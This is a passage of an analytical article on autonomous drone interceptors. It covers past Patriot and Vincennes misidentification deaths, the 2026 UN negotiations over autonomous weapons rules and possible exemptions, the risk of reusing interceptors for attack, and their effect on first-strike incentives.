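The next day an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that appeared to be targeting his aircraft, but killed no one. On 2 April Patriots misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

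A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on these accidents in 2005. It found that the electronic identification system performed poorly, that batteries and other sensors didn't share enough information, and that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic. Those procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units. With so many friendly flights, even a very small error rate was likely to lead to deaths. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

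More human control doesn't rule out mistakes either. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, and this data could have prevented the mistake. But crew members, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, reported that the aircraft was descending towards them.

The directive mentions most of these dangers. Its list of possible causes of failure includes human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, jamming and decoys, according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

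### What changes with many cheap interceptors

A Patriot missile reaches its target very quickly, but its price gives a commander some reason to hesitate before firing. An interceptor drone costs a few thousand dollars, so a crew loses little by launching one at a doubtful track. That is acceptable if someone checks the target again before impact. Many interceptors fly for a minute or two and carry a camera, which would have helped the Patriot crew. A two-seat jet is hard to mistake for a missile on camera, at least when the interceptor is chasing it from behind. When the two meet head-on at jet speeds, there is hardly time to look.

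The risk of a mistaken attack also grows with the number of crews. Suppose a helicopter flies through an area covered by 100 interceptor crews, and each crew independently has a one in 10,000 chance of attacking it by mistake. The chance that at least one attacks is about 1%. If the helicopter makes the same flight every day, an attack becomes more likely than not after about ten weeks.

Most of these separate errors disappear if all the crews share one correct picture of the airspace, but if that picture is wrong, every crew within reach may launch. A swarm run by a single planner has the same risk. It would need to check identity using sources independent of the planner's data, such as transponders, flight plans or an onboard camera with different software.

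Speed has given crewed aircraft some protection. A Sting can catch a helicopter or a light aircraft but not a fighter at cruising speed. Jet interceptors will be able to catch far more, and even a slow interceptor can hit a fighter coming in to land, as the Tornado was.

### The decision in Geneva

States have argued about autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 they gave a group of experts until the end of 2028 to draw up international rules, with work starting in 2027. They put off deciding whether the rules will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

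Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support or are open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary rules. Russia argued that existing law is enough. Its delegate said that each state should decide how to exercise human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September. China welcomed the experts' work and asked for a new mandate that everyone could accept, but did not call for a treaty at that meeting. Turkey opposed using the experts' text as a basis for binding rules, according to another United Nations transcript.

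An earlier version of that text required people to review targets that AI had selected. American and Russian diplomats got the group to delete this requirement on the last day of talks in early September, IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports, citing the Washington Post. Tan adds that they also removed wording on predictable and reliable operation. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still considered the result good enough to start negotiating from.

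A rule requiring human review of AI-selected targets would have greatly affected interceptor swarms. Depending on its wording, a person might have had to check every attack drone, or only the list of hostile tracks.

### Would interceptors be exempt?

In his 2025 briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), named the treatment of existing defensive systems as one of the controversial points. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text*, left open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" but excluded none by name. It also stated that a weapon used only to destroy objects still counts. An autonomous interceptor would therefore probably be covered, despite the word "lethal" in the group's name.

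Two proposals at the final session could have changed this, although neither was specifically about air defence. South Korea suggested adding lethal force, or causing a person's death, to the definition, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). That would probably have exempted an interceptor built only to hit drones. Panama and Ireland opposed narrowing the definition, and New Zealand was cautious.

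The other proposal concerned weapons whose targets a person has already chosen, including "fire-and-forget" missiles that need no guidance after launch. The draft left these out of the definition. Ireland called this a loophole, because the longer a weapon operates, the less reliable the person's original judgement becomes. The objection applies strongly to a drone that loiters for hours, but much less to a multicopter that reaches its target two minutes after launch.

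Delegates also disagreed about wording that matters a lot for swarms. Bangladesh wanted the exclusion to cover only "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to pick each one. The exclusion would then apply if an operator approved 40 known tracks, but not if they approved a zone in advance.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has the clearest position on which objects autonomous weapons may attack. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting others to military objectives "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. These are less likely than other targets to be civilian by the time the weapon strikes. The paper contrasts them with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to ordinary passengers.

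A Shahed should easily qualify as a military objective by nature, since it has no civilian use. A shop-bought quadcopter that soldiers use for scouting looks identical to a hobbyist's drone and is a military objective only because of who is flying it. Under the Red Cross proposal, a swarm could probably attack Shaheds autonomously, but a person would have to select quadcopters of this kind as targets.

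Under the December draft, states would also have to restrict an autonomous weapon to a defined perimeter and limit how long it operates and how many engagements it carries out. A single ramming interceptor meets the last limit automatically because it can make only one successful attack. But the draft defined a weapon system as a combination of one or more weapons and other components, so a whole swarm might count as one system that makes 40 attacks. An army could meet the perimeter rule by keeping interceptors within a few kilometres of each protected asset, though the interceptors would then be less able to help one another.

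### Reusing interceptors for attack

Critics can point out that very little of what interceptor swarms do depends on the target being in the air. Ukraine's first interceptors were ordinary quadcopters, the same kind both armies use against vehicles and soldiers. The methods for assigning drones to targets work equally well for any list of targets, and an interceptor factory could presumably make other drones. The Red Cross warns that armed groups and governments may acquire or modify autonomous weapons that target people, and that police forces might use them too.

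Legal exemptions for defence can spread in a similar way. An analyst told Breaking Defense that the 2023 directive made it easier to develop armed robots, because it exempts self-defence systems on uncrewed vehicles from senior review if they target equipment. Such a vehicle may be defending itself while taking part in an attack.

The reply is that attackers don't need interceptors, because cheap attack drones are already available in enormous numbers and some have automated guidance. Recognising a Shahed against the sky is also much easier than distinguishing a soldier from a farmer, or a military truck from a civilian one, so software that works well in air defence may not be safe or even useful on the ground.

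This reply seems convincing for the aircraft and for terminal guidance. It is weaker for coordination, because neither side in Ukraine yet uses real swarms on a large scale. If armies first get coordination software working reliably in air defence, that work could help them build attacking swarms. Designers can restrict an interceptor to targets in the air, and sellers can insist on that restriction, but an owner with access to the software may be able to remove it.

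### Whether a shield makes attack more likely

Strategists have worried since the first missile defences that defensive weapons could make attacks easier. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences, partly because a country that could block retaliation might be more willing to strike first. Air defences have also supported conventional attacks. In October 1973 Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles, and suffered heavy losses when they later advanced beyond the missiles' range. Interceptors that can move with an army could protect it in the same way as it advances.

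The best evidence on the other side is the harm people would suffer without a defence. Ukraine stopped about three-quarters of the drones that Russia launched in October 2026. With no defence, four times as many would have got through. Cheap drones also make surprise attacks more effective. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia in trucks and used them to destroy bombers parked at several air bases. That attack came during a war, but a country could try the same thing to start one.

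Suppose one side has 40 bombers on the ground and the other launches 100 drones at them, each of which destroys a bomber if it gets through. Without interceptors, the attacker can destroy all 40. If interceptors stop 90% of the drones, the defender loses about ten bombers and has 30 left to retaliate. The attacker would need around 400 drones to destroy all 40, and that many would be much harder to hide in trucks.

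Interceptors could also protect the attacker from retaliation. If the victim responds with 100 drones and the attacker's interceptors are as good as its own, only ten get through. Interceptors on both sides would therefore reduce both what a first strike achieves and the damage the attacker suffers in return, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

Whether interceptors make it safer to attack first depends mainly on what the victim retaliates with. The interceptors of 2026 work against drones but not ballistic missiles, so a country that relied on them for protection when it attacked would still be exposed to the heaviest weapons. For now, interceptors probably reduce the gains from a surprise drone attack more than they reduce the damage from retaliation. That could change if jet interceptors become good enough to stop large numbers of cruise missiles, especially if the victim has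 few other ways to hit back.
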